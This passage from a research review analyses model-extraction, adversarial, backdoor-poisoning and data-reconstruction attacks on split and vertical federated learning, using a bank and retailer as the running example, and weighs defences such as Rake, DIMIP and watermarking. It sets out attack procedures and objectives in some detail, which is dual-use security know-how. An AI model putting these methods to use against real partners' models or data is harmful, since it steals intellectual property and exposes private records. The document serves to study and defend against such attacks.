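| Handwritten digits | 5 | about 99% | 63.4% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | about 93% | 74.2% | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | about 80% | 13.6% | 69.8% | 73.5% |

Building the copy while the server's model was being trained gave a better result than starting afterwards, as it did for clients using EMGAN. In one test on digits, skipping the first 100 batches raised the copy's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%. Gao and Zhang suggest that the server's model is too unstable at the start of training to be a useful guide.

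The gain over training alone is large, especially on Tiny ImageNet, though starting from a public image model would probably have narrowed it. Much of the gain comes from layers the server already owns. It trained those layers on the client's embeddings, so they contain much of what the joint model learned from the client's data.

This also seems to explain why the surrogate could recognise classes missing from the server's data. When the server had no pictures of the digit 3, the surrogate identified 95% of the 3s it was shown. When the missing class was deer in CIFAR-10, it identified 70%. A model the server trained alone couldn't recognise the missing class at all.

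PCAT has weaknesses too. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when the server used similar images from another dataset instead of the client's own. On digits, a surrogate with the same structure as the client's model reached 97.2% and a more complex one did just as well, but a simpler one reached only 73.6%. Giving the client more layers also helped protect its model, with PCAT's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet falling from 79.0% with one client layer to 68.6% with four.

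Gao and Zhang report that PCAT clearly outperforms UnSplit, but the comparison isn't fair. Most of the UnSplit results they quote match figures in the UnSplit paper, which used different networks. On CIFAR-10, the model being copied was 71% accurate in the UnSplit results and 93.2% accurate in the PCAT results. PCAT also used labelled images, which UnSplit doesn't need. Both attacks may have had relatively easy targets. According to *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), studies of such attacks often use shallow client models that are unusually wide for their inputs, which leaves more information in the embeddings.

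The bank could easily get the labels, but it would also need purchase histories, preferably for its own customers, because its top model takes an embedding from each company. If the histories came from people who aren't its customers, the bank would have to pair each one with someone else's banking data, and the surrogate would learn from combinations that don't come from any one person.

### Learning from matched inputs and embeddings

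If the bank had purchase histories and the retailer's embeddings for the same customers, it could train a surrogate directly. In an attack by Xu and co-workers, the active party queries the trained bottom model with auxiliary records and trains the surrogate to minimise the squared distance to the returned embeddings. Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested this attack in *Model Rake* (2025), using VFL with four passive parties that each held a quarter of the columns.

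| Dataset | Joint model's accuracy | Accuracy with surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 80.4% | 79.0% | 93.1% |
| Particle collisions | 80.0% | 79.8% | 97.7% |
| Rice varieties | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Bank customers who leave | 86.7% | 86.3% | 97.1% |

This is strong evidence that an active party can copy a bottom model in VFL, but the attacker had a lot of data. Its auxiliary set was a tenth of each dataset, or about 60,000 records for forest cover. An active party with that many records and their labels could train a new model without copying anything, and *Model Rake* doesn't compare the attack with that alternative.

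The bank also can't normally submit a purchase history of its choice, because it sends only an identifier. To get matched pairs without changing the protocol, the bank would need to know the purchases of people already in the retailer's database. It could ask its own employees for their shopping records, for example, but that would give it hundreds of records rather than tens of thousands.

### VENOM: copying which customers are similar

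Passive parties can try to disrupt this attack by altering their embeddings. *Model Rake* proposes a defence, Rake, that gives each passive party two bottom models. A secret rule assigns each record to one of them, and extra training terms push the two models' outputs apart. If one model would output (4, 0) and the other (0, 4) for the same purchases, a surrogate that minimises squared error learns to output the average, (2, 2), which neither model would produce. On the forest data, Rake cut the attack's fidelity to 34.2% while the joint model's accuracy stayed at 80.3%.

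*Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents VENOM, an attack that gets around much of that defence. Qinbo Zhang led the work on both, a year apart. VENOM tries to copy the relations between embeddings as well as their values. If the retailer's model treats two customers as similar, the surrogate should do so too, even if noise has moved both embeddings.

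PaperNotes' *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*, a summary of the study, describes the attack as follows:

1. The active party queries the bottom model with auxiliary records and collects the embeddings.
2. It makes two slightly altered versions of each embedding and trains an encoder to recognise that they belong together. This *contrastive learning* makes the encoder less sensitive to small disturbances.
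3. For each record, it uses the encoder's output to find the most similar and least similar tenth of the auxiliary records.
4. It trains a surrogate to match the original embeddings while keeping similar records close together and dissimilar ones apart.

The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{value}} + L_{\text{shape}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{near}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{far}}.$$

$L_{\text{value}}$ is the squared distance from the original embedding. $L_{\text{shape}}$ compares how the values are distributed across the embedding's dimensions. $L_{\text{near}}$ falls as the surrogate's output becomes more similar to those of the record's near neighbours, and $L_{\text{far}}$ falls as it becomes less similar to those of the far ones. $L_{\text{near}}$ and $L_{\text{far}}$ both use the encoder from step 2, with its weights fixed.

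The tests covered two tabular datasets (bank customers and diabetes), the particle collisions, and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They used VFL with two passive parties. The next table shows accuracy under some of the stronger defences. "Directional noise" stands for two related methods that choose the direction of the noise based on how the bottom model responds to changes in its input.

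| Dataset | Defence | Joint model | Matching values only | VENOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Directional noise | 95.3% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Directional noise | 69.6% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rake | 82.4% | 17.4% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rake | 61.8% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Bank customers | Rake | 85.8% | 45.8% | 79.4% |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | Rake | 76.4% | 46.8% | 67.5% |

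Directional noise left VENOM 4 to 8 points short of the joint model. Rake left it 6 to 14 points short, although Rake had almost completely stopped the older attack on the two ten-class datasets. The result for bank customers is hard to judge without knowing how common each answer is.

Machine Heart's *When Usability Becomes a Weakness* also lists projection and pruning among the defences that leave exploitable structure. Pruning, which removes the smallest values from an embedding, already did little against the older attack, which still reached 88.7% fidelity on the forest data. Projection multiplies every embedding by a random matrix. If the matrix stays the same, as the top model would normally require, a surrogate can learn the bottom model and the projection as one function. PaperNotes doesn't give separate results for VENOM against either defence.

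Removing neighbour matching reduced VENOM's accuracy the most, from 52.6% to 24.7% on CIFAR-10 under Rake. When VENOM looked for neighbours among the raw embeddings instead of the encoder's outputs, its accuracy was 32.0%.

VENOM still needs suitable auxiliary data. Zhang and colleagues say that it works with data from a different distribution, but according to PaperNotes, this depends on how different the data are. Images from CIFAR-100 worked moderately well against a CIFAR-10 model, while handwritten digits failed. VENOM needs inputs matched with embeddings instead of the labelled inputs that PCAT needs, and it assumes that the active party can keep querying the bottom model, so its assumptions aren't simply weaker than PCAT's.

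### Does a useful embedding have to be easy to copy?

VENOM argues that the passive party's embeddings must place similar records close together for the top model to predict well, but that an attacker can use this same structure to train a copy of that party's model.

This explains why adding noise is such a limited defence, but Rake is a partial counterexample. It can send two customers with nearly identical purchases to different bottom models, which place them far apart by design. The top model can still learn that both positions mean "likely to repay", because it can classify embeddings without every pair of similar customers staying close. On the tabular data in *Model Rake*, this separation barely affected the joint model's accuracy.

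However, the image results suggest that the separation can reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, the joint model was 82.4% accurate with Rake and 95.3% with directional noise. The trade-off may be substantial for some tasks and very small for others.

Another weakness of Rake is that its two bottom models produce clearly different outputs, so the bank could probably tell which of them produced a given embedding. It could then train a surrogate on the embeddings from just one model. Each model has learned the whole task from a random half of the customers, so a good copy of either one should work for all customers. The *Model Rake* study tested an attacker that knew about the defence and trained two surrogates, but did not know which records went to which model. The attacker's fidelity rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two.

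### What the bank could do with the copy

The bank could make predictions alone if it had a copy of the retailer's bottom model. Gao and Zhang point out that it could then stop sharing the revenue.

For existing customers, the bank may not need a copy, because it can store the embeddings it has already received and reuse them until the customers' purchases change or the top model is retrained. A copied bottom model is useful for new applicants and customers whose data have changed.

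The bank would still need those people's purchase data, in the same columns and units that the retailer uses. It might get this by asking applicants for their loyalty-card history or by buying similar data elsewhere. If it can't get the data, it can't run the copied model, and it is in the same position as the active party in the experiment by Sun and colleagues after its partner left.

The PCAT results suggest that copying the retailer's model can work better than training a new one when the bank has few records from the retailer's side. With tens of thousands of records, the bank might not need to copy the model.

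## What later attacks does a stolen copy make easier?

With a copy of the joint model, a retailer could test altered purchase histories on its own computers until one made a bad payer look creditworthy, then send that version to the bank. Experimenting on the real model would be slower, and the bank might notice the odd queries. A copy could also help a bank work out a customer's purchases from the embedding the retailer sends.

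### Why an input that fools the copy can fool the original

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each input value and shifts every value in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(s(x), y)\big)$$

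Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value. The attacker needs a model's weights to calculate this gradient, so it uses the surrogate $s$. The altered input *transfers* if the original model $f$ also gets it wrong. This happens often, because models that have learned the same task tend to react similarly to changes in the input.

An input that fools a high-fidelity surrogate won't necessarily fool the joint model. Suppose customers who spend a lot on groceries also spend a lot on travel. A joint model that uses only grocery spending and a surrogate that uses only travel spending would agree about almost every customer. But if the retailer inflates a customer's travel spending to fool the surrogate, the joint model's answer won't change.

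Li and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate to the original model in split federated learning (SFL). Each surrogate combined the client's own layers with new layers trained on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They used FGSM and targeted projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 50 small steps towards a wrong class chosen at random.

| Server layers | Surrogate's fidelity | FGSM success | Targeted PGD success |
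|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 77.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 71.8% | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Targeted PGD still worked 99.5% of the time with six server layers, then fell to 73.4% with seven.

However, the surrogate and the original shared the client's layers, which made up nine of the eleven layers when the server had two. If altering an image distorts the output of these shared layers, the server's layers receive the same distorted output as the client's copy of them, however good that copy is. So the decline in the table may come from having fewer shared layers as well as from a worse copy. Li and colleagues also didn't try adversarial images made with a network that the client had trained alone on the same 1,000 images, so the advantage of having the copy is unknown.

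They suggest that a high-fidelity surrogate could also guide a bit-flip attack, which ruins a model by corrupting a few bits of its stored weights. They didn't test this, and it seems unlikely to work. The surrogate's version of the server's layers starts from random weights, so its most sensitive bits probably differ from the server's. The client would also need some way to alter the server's memory.

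### Overruling the other party's features

A passive party in VFL can alter only its own columns, whereas an SFL client can alter a whole image. In the earlier example, the bank approves a customer if $a + b$ is positive, where the retailer's feature $a$ runs from −3 to 3 and the bank's feature $b$ is −2 or 2. If the retailer reports 3 for a customer whose real value is −1, the bank approves the customer whatever $b$ is. If $b$ could be as low as −4, the retailer would have to report a value above 4, which no real customer has.

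Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, present PGAC, an attack in which a passive party looks for inputs that dominate the prediction. One motive is financial, because if partners earn more when their features have more influence on predictions, a party that dominates them can take most of the reward.

The attacker has no labels for the training images, but it has labelled pictures from another source, such as a shop's product photos when the joint model classifies webcam pictures. It uses these to train a surrogate top model, or *proxy*. Part of the training makes the embeddings of the two kinds of pictures hard to tell apart, so that a proxy trained on product photos also works on webcam pictures. The outside pictures may include classes that the training images lack, so the attacker gives less weight to any class that the proxy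 rarely predicts for the training images. It also gives the training images provisional labels and adjusts the proxy to reproduce the gradients that the active party returned.

To find a dominating input, the attacker substitutes outside pictures for the other party's features, then alters its own part of the image until the stolen copy predicts the desired class with every substitute.

Liu and Jiang tested PGAC in two-party VFL, with each party holding half of every image. The table compares PGAC with a proxy trained on real labelled training data, and with the best of three methods that craft the inputs on pre-trained image models.

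| Dataset | Real data: fidelity | Real data: success | PGAC: fidelity | PGAC: success | Pre-trained model: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 96.0% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet-Caltech | 92.4% | 97.7% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 61.2% |
| DomainNet | 88.2% | 92.9% | 83.8% | 89.4% | 60.3% |

An attacker could therefore succeed about 60% of the time without copying anything from the joint model. The proxy added about 30 points.

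Only part of that gain came from a closer copy. In a stripped-down version of PGAC on Office-31, the proxy had only 42.1% fidelity, yet 52.7% of the attacks succeeded. Better training raised fidelity to 91.8% and success to 83.8%. Using more varied stand-ins for the other party's features added the last 12 points of success without changing fidelity. Liu and Jiang didn't test gradient matching separately, so the active party's messages may have contributed much less than the outside pictures.

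Liu and Jiang report 82.1% fidelity and 85.2% success even when 32 other passive parties took part and the attacker had only 1.5% of each image. This is hard to believe, because so little of an image should rarely be enough to tell ten kinds of objects apart. They don't explain how the proxy could achieve these results.

An attacker doesn't need outside pictures if the joint model supplies the labels. In *VTarbel*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the active party tells every participant the predicted class, but not the probabilities. The passive party behaves honestly at first while it collects these predictions. It then trains a surrogate by model completion, using the predictions in place of true labels. For the remaining records, it alters its features until the surrogate predicts the class it wants.

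The party didn't need many predictions to build the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 86.2% accurate with predictions for 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, and no more accurate with predictions for all 10,000.

In these two-party VFL experiments, the active party also screened the embeddings and rejected any that looked abnormal. The attack still got the desired answer for 89% to 96% of test records in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The highest figure overstates the attack's effect, because it comes from film reviews, half of which already belonged to the desired class. The attack did much worse on handwritten digits in table form (38.8%) and on CIFAR-100 (40.8%, counting the top five guesses).

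### Attacking without a copy

In the example above, the retailer can learn that reporting 3 works without a surrogate, by noticing that the bank approves every customer with that value. It can then send one of those customers' embeddings in place of a bad payer's. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a *replay attack*. In that paper, the attacker sees the joint model's output probabilities and stores its own embeddings for records that the model confidently puts in the desired class.

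Their *generation attack* makes a new embedding instead. The attacker nudges one number in the embedding at a time, sees how the joint model's probabilities change, and moves the number in the direction that helps. At two queries per step, 300 steps take 600 queries. This attack doesn't need a surrogate either, because the attacker queries the joint model directly.

The abstract reports close to 90% success on a binary classifier for a party with 10% of the features, but that result comes from combining the attacks with poisoning, not from replay alone. During training, the party adds a fixed noise pattern to its embeddings for some records it knows are in the desired class, and the top model learns to associate the pattern with that class. In most of the experiments, the party added the pattern to 1% of the records in the class.

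Without poisoning, the replay attack worked mainly when the party had more than half of the features. On CIFAR-10, with half of each image, replay succeeded about 30% of the time without poisoning and 47% with it. Poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%.

Replay also depends on how much the joint model relies on the party's features. Qiu and colleagues tested this on a dataset of Android apps, using poisoning in every case. Replay always worked when the attacker had the table of app characteristics, such as the number of permissions, but it worked 22% of the time when the attacker had only the written descriptions. The generation attack worked 100% of the time with either, but on other data its success varied widely between classes. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had 30% of each image, the generation attack made the model classify horses as deer 87.2%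 of the time but as cars only 0.01% of the time.

Tan and colleagues tested more directly what a surrogate adds. In one version of their attack, the party reused the features of random records that the joint model had already put in the desired class. They also tested an attack by He and co-workers that uses labelled examples of that class to build a representative embedding. The table shows the share of test records that received the desired answer in two-party VFL with screening.

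| Dataset and bottom model | No attack | Random reuse | Representative embedding | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images in table form | 9.6% | 35.8% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 9.2% | 60.3% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9.0% | 40.7% | 80.7% | 90.3% |
| Question topics, DistilBERT | 15.5% | 73.1% | 40.3% | 91.0% |

Attacks using the surrogate scored 18 to 54 points higher than random reuse, and only 5 to 10 points higher than the representative embedding on CIFAR-10. But the attacker with a surrogate didn't need any true labels.

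Tan and colleagues also report a 0% success rate when the attack used an untrained surrogate. This result doesn't show how much the copy alone contributes, because the attacking party also lacked the estimate of which embeddings the active party would reject. If the attacking party had behaved honestly, the model would have given the desired answer for 9% to 16% of records, so attacking with an untrained surrogate was worse than not attacking.

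A surrogate is less useful to an attacker that can query the real model freely. When Qiu and colleagues hid the probabilities, the attacker had to train a surrogate on labels for 1% of the training records, and the generation attack became less effective. The attack still worked well when the attacker held more than half of the features, or more than 30% in binary tasks.

The retailer probably gains most from a copy when its columns have a moderate influence on the bank's decision. If purchases nearly decide the outcome, replay is enough without a copy. When purchases hardly matter, even a perfect copy may not help the retailer find a realistic purchase history that changes the decision.

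### Recovering another party's records

A copy of the retailer's bottom model would let the bank produce as many pairs of purchases and embeddings as it liked. The bank could then train an *inverse network* on these pairs to turn embeddings back into purchases, and apply it to real customers' embeddings.

*UIFV* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two-party VFL with the active party as the attacker. The attacker has labelled records similar to the passive party's but can't run them through the real bottom model, so it trains a surrogate bottom model, or *shadow model*, in much the same way as in the PCAT attack. The inverse network then learns from the shadow model's embeddings.

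Yang and colleagues also tried three methods that don't need a shadow model. For the three financial datasets, the table shows the share of a person's values that the attacker recovered. A category counted as recovered if it matched exactly, and a number if it was off by no more than a tenth of the column's range. The CIFAR-10 column gives structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

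| What the attacker has | Bank marketing | Income | Credit cards | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records and a shadow model | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Similar records and real queries | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.85 |
| Made-up records and real queries | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% | 0.58 |
| A few real records with their embeddings | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% | 0.81 |
| Random guesses | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% | – |

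On the financial data, real queries with similar records worked better than the shadow model. A shadow model is still useful because the bank normally can't make such queries. The bank might instead use a handful of customers whose records it already knows. On CIFAR-10, 64 real images with their embeddings gave an SSIM of 0.81, and eight gave 0.74. The shopping records of a few bank employees might therefore be enough to start with.

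The financial results probably overstate how much the embeddings reveal. Random guessing is a very weak comparison, since an attacker with similar records could guess the most common or average value in each column. That guess would often count as correct if most customers give the same answer to a question, or if a few very rich customers widen a column's range. The shadow-model attack recovered 89.2% of the bank marketing values even with the strongest random noise that Yang and colleagues added to the embeddings, so part of its score may come from such typical values. The image result is more convincing because an average picture wouldn't look much like any particular one.

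PASTA, the attack from *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, uses a shadow model to recover images held by the active party, though Yang and colleagues warn that a passive party may struggle to train a good one. Once PASTA has a shadow model and a rough first guess, it uses gradients to guide another network that improves the guess. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos.

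These scores are well below the 0.89 in *UIFV*. The experiments differ, but one would expect an attacker that receives gradients instead of embeddings to score lower. The scores also don't measure how much the shadow model contributed, because an attacker could predict the rest of a face fairly well from one part, even without gradients.

### Which assumptions hold in practice?

The August 2026 backdoor study by Zhao and colleagues compared nine attacks in VFL under the same conditions, including the attack by Qiu and colleagues. It used CIFAR-10 and five datasets in which different parties' features come from naturally separate sources. Success in the next table is averaged over all the classes an attacker might choose, so an attack that changed nothing would score about one divided by the number of classes.

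| Dataset | Classes | Expected with no effect | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUHAR (human activities) | 18 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 5 | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Satellite images | 4 | 25.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 64.1% |
| Vehicles | 3 | 33.3% | 89.6% |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | 2 | 50.0% | 96.3% |

The attack barely worked on the human activity data but was very effective on the vehicle and web image data. On satellite images, it also reduced the joint model's accuracy from 66.8% to 54.3%, a drop the active party would surely notice.

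Zhao and colleagues found that effective attacks generally produced embeddings that stood out clearly from honest ones. Attacks that were hard to detect mostly failed. Some were also erratic, and one went from 100% success to 0% between consecutive epochs.

On the satellite data, almost all the attacks worked best when they aimed for the most common class. This is worrying for a bank because the most common class in lending is usually "will repay", the answer a dishonest retailer would want.

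The study covers backdoors that an attacker plants during training, whereas PGAC and VTarbel change inputs only after training, so its success rates don't apply to them. Its objection that a passive party may not know the task or see the model's output probabilities still applies. PGAC needs outside pictures that cover the joint model's classes, and the attacker has to know that its desired class is among them. For VTarbel, the attacker has to know the number of classes and have a supply of predicted labels.

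It is more reasonable to assume that the passive party sees some outcomes than that it sees probabilities. Zhao and colleagues outline a practical attack in which the passive party sends altered embeddings after deployment and observes the responses. A retailer that offers the bank's credit at the checkout sees which customers are approved, and that could be enough to train a surrogate, as in VTarbel, or to replay an approved customer's embedding.

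The generation attack would be much harder to carry out. The retailer would need the bank to score the same people repeatedly and reveal the exact probabilities, but the bank starts each prediction.

Most of these objections don't apply to an active party that wants to reconstruct its partner's data. The bank defined the task and already receives the embeddings. It only needs records similar to the retailer's, or a few customers whose purchases it already knows.

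## What does the owner lose, and can ownership be proved?

The bank's most valuable contribution to the joint model is probably its labels, which it got by lending to customers and losing money on those who defaulted. The retailer contributes purchase histories that the bank can't easily get elsewhere. Training produces the weights of the bottom models and the top model, which neither company had before. Because neither company can make a prediction alone, each can ask for a share of the revenue from the model.

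Copying most directly threatens the bank and the retailer's dependence on each other. Suppose the joint model saves the bank £1 million a year compared with the best model it could train alone. The retailer could then charge up to £1 million for its embeddings. If the bank makes an equally good copy of the retailer's bottom model and can buy similar purchase data for £200,000, the most the retailer can charge falls to £200,000, even though it still has all its data and its own model.

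When the retailer leaves, the bank loses the embeddings for future customers even if the retailer copies nothing. If the retailer does make a copy, the bank also faces competition, because the retailer can score customers for its own store card or for a rival lender with a bottom model that the bank's labels helped to train. The bank still has the labels but is no longer the only company that profits from them. The harm from this competition depends on how much better the retailer's predictor is than one it could have trained alone.

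Sun and colleagues regard the departing party's bottom model as a leak of the active party's intellectual property, because the active party paid for the labels. Every gradient that trained the bottom model depended on those labels, which is why model completion needs so few labelled records.

### Keeping the remaining model working

Sun and colleagues call their method of preparing the top model for a departure *Party-wise Dropout*. It replaces the passive party's embedding with zeros in a random share $p$ of training rounds, so the average loss is

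$$(1-p)\,L(h_B, h_R) + p\,L(h_B, 0).$$

The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 in two-party VFL.

| Share of rounds without the passive party | Accuracy before it leaves | Accuracy after it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.95% | 26.65% |
| 5% | 44.58% | 32.01% |
| 10% | 44.29% | 32.03% |
| 30% | 42.11% | 33.05% |
| 50% | 40.29% | 33.85% |
| Active party trained alone | – | 34.02% |

Leaving out the partner in one round out of 20 brought most of the benefit, with a drop of 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the method added more than seven points after the partner left, with almost no drop beforehand.

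With only one partner, though, the bank could more simply train a second model on its own features, keep it in reserve, and switch to it when the retailer leaves. By the figures in the table, this would give 44.95% before the departure and 34.02% after, which is better than every dropout setting. Like dropout, it would also avoid shutting down the service to retrain, which Sun and colleagues argue a company can't do. Party-wise Dropout makes more sense with many partners, because it needs only one model. With five partners, the bank would need 31 reserve models to cover every combination of departures.

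### Limiting what the leaver keeps

Party-wise Dropout does nothing about the knowledge that the retailer takes away. For that, Sun and colleagues propose *DIMIP*, which trains the passive party's bottom model to produce embeddings that reveal little about the label on their own. The bank does all the extra work:

1. It receives the retailer's embeddings $h_R$ as usual.
2. It trains an auxiliary predictor $q$ to guess the label from $h_R$ alone.
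3. It updates its own bottom model and the top model to improve the joint prediction.
4. It returns a gradient that also makes the auxiliary predictor's task harder.

The loss behind the returned gradient is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{joint}} + \lambda\,\big[\log q(y \mid h_R) - \log q(y' \mid h_R)\big],$$

where $y$ is the true label, $y'$ is the label of a randomly chosen record, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Lowering this loss makes the true label look less likely to the auxiliary predictor and the random one more likely.

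An embedding that can't predict default on its own can still help the bank do so. Suppose customers default when they spend a lot relative to their income. If big spenders also tend to earn more, they might default no more often than anyone else, and the retailer couldn't predict default from spending alone. The bank knows customers' incomes, so it can combine them with the spending figure to predict default.

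On CIFAR-10, DIMIP cut the accuracy of the model completion attack to 10%, the same as guessing, and lowered the joint model's accuracy by less than two points. Older defences that add noise to the gradients or compress them lowered it by more than 12 points for the same protection. The partnership had raised the active party's accuracy by only 11.7 points, so those defences removed all of its benefit. On CIFAR-100, where the partnership had added 10.9 points, DIMIP cut the attack's accuracy to 1% and lowered the joint model's by less than three points.

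Sun and colleagues also report that the attack did no better than guessing when the passive party had all the training labels. This result overstates DIMIP's protection, because a party with all those labels could discard its bottom model and train a new one, which reached 59.7% in their experiment. The attacker must therefore have kept its bottom model largely fixed and trained only an output head. In the original version of model completion, the attacker retrains both, which would be a harder test for DIMIP.

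The retailer might also save earlier versions of its bottom model. These could reveal more than the final version, because the attack's accuracy fell towards 10% during training. Sun and colleagues tested only model completion and its active variant, not attacks that recover labels from the gradients.

Combining the two methods, with the partner left out of 5% of rounds, gave the active party about five points more accuracy after the partner departed than DIMIP alone did. The joint model lost less than three points of accuracy.

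The passive party's procedure doesn't change under DIMIP, so it wouldn't notice the defence. A retailer that expected to keep a useful bottom model would have one that the bank had deliberately made useless to it.

### Marking a model that nobody holds whole

If the bank can't stop the retailer from taking a useful model, it might want to prove where that model came from. A *watermark* is a hidden mark that the owner puts into a model during training. Some watermarks encode a string of bits in the weights, so the owner needs access to the weights to check them. Others are deliberate backdoors, which the owner can check by querying the suspect model with the secret trigger.

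In horizontal federated learning, the server can put a different watermark in each client's copy of the whole model. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) reserves part of the weights for this purpose. In a split model, a client can't access the server's weights, and the server doesn't control the client's inputs or weights.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, get around this by giving each side its own kind of mark. Their scheme, RISE, is for split federated learning (SFL). Each client adds a private trigger pattern to a small share of its images and changes their labels to a class of its choice. The server writes bits into its normalisation layers by adding a penalty to the training loss:

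$$L + \alpha \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - b_i\, (W_i \cdot M_i))$$

Here $W_i$ is a row of weights, $M_i$ is a column of a secret random matrix, and $b_i$ is the bit to store. The penalty disappears once $W_i \cdot M_i$ has the same sign as $b_i$ and is large enough. (Tang and colleagues write the bits as 0 and 1, but the formula works only if −1 stands for 0.)

With ten clients on CIFAR-10, the clients' triggers worked 99.3% of the time and the server recovered all the bits of its own mark. The model's accuracy was 81.8%, the same as without marks. Tang and colleagues report that marking lowers accuracy by no more than 2% across network types, but in their results one network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 47.5% to 44.0%. The client marks were also less reliable in some cases, such as MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, where the detection rate was 69.9%.

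RISE doesn't settle who owns the model. In its largest test, 50 clients each had their own trigger in the same network. A working trigger is evidence that a client took part in training, but each of the other 49 could use its own trigger to produce the same evidence.

### A mark the client can't refuse

A client that intends to steal the model won't voluntarily put the server's watermark in it. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the gradients the server returns to force the watermark into the client's layers. In U-shaped SFL, the client keeps its labels as well as its inputs. The server runs the later layers and sends the output back to the client, which calculates the loss.

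In the Sigil scheme, the server has a secret matrix and a secret string of 50 bits. It multiplies each embedding by the matrix, and the sign of each number in the product gives one bit. Suppose a client's embedding is $(1, -2)$ and one column of the matrix is $(3, 1)$. The result is $3 - 2 = 1$, which is positive, so the bit is 1. If the corresponding secret bit is 0, the server adds an extra gradient that pushes the result down. It limits this addition to a fraction of the ordinary gradient's size so that the client doesn't notice.

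The owner checks a suspect model by feeding it random inputs and counting the matching bits. An unmarked model matches about half by chance. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 70% after testing 100 random marks on 30 unmarked models. On CIFAR-10, with the extra gradient capped at a tenth of the ordinary one, all the bits matched and accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.6% for an unmarked model. Across four combinations of network and dataset, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.6 points.

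The marks in both schemes also survived attempts to remove them from a copied model. RISE's marks were still over 99% detectable after up to 50 epochs of fine-tuning. Sigil's mark survived 100 fine-tuning steps, although that is only about half a pass over CIFAR-10 if the batches were as large as in training. Removing 80% of the weights left 94.6% of the bits in Sigil's mark intact, but the resulting model was no better than guessing and so not worth stealing.

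A thief can defeat Sigil more easily by reordering the numbers in the embedding and adjusting the next layer to match. The model's predictions stay the same, but $(1, -2)$ becomes $(-2, 1)$, which changes the result from 1 to −5 and flips the bit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Would a mark survive extraction?

Both studies tested altered copies of the original weights, not surrogates that an attacker had trained by extraction. Dai and colleagues state that Sigil's purpose is to identify leaked weights, not to stop attacks that imitate a model's behaviour.

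RISE's server mark would almost certainly be missing from such a surrogate, because the attacker starts with random weights. The client triggers would probably be missing too, unless they appeared in the attacker's training data or the surrogate reused the client's layers. Sigil's mark might survive some attacks because it is a pattern in the embeddings, and a surrogate that learned to reproduce the embeddings could also learn the pattern. There is no reason to expect the mark in a surrogate that an attacker trained without using the embeddings, as in PCAT.

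No one seems to have published a watermark designed for VFL. A retailer has no labels to change, and if it put triggers in its columns, the bank could reasonably treat them as a backdoor attack. Sigil looks easier to adapt, because the bank also controls the gradients it returns. Its mark might survive model completion, in which the retailer fine-tunes its real bottom model instead of building a surrogate. But the bank would need to run the retailer's model to check for the mark, and finding it would prove only that the model came from the joint training, which the retailer wouldn't dispute. They would disagree about whether the retailer was allowed to use the model for anything else.

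### Trade secrets learned through permitted access

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) is similar. Labels, weights and gradients could all qualify, but a bank that sent out gradients with no confidentiality agreement might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

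Raw data generally don't qualify as trade secrets unless they are, for example, unique or hard to obtain, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide *Trade secrets and digital objects*. A retailer's purchase histories might meet that condition.

The retailer gets its gradients without breaking into anything. Under the EU directive, a company may learn a secret by studying or testing an object it lawfully possesses, unless it has a legal duty that limits this. The directive also treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as legitimate "except when otherwise contractually agreed". US law likewise doesn't count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means.

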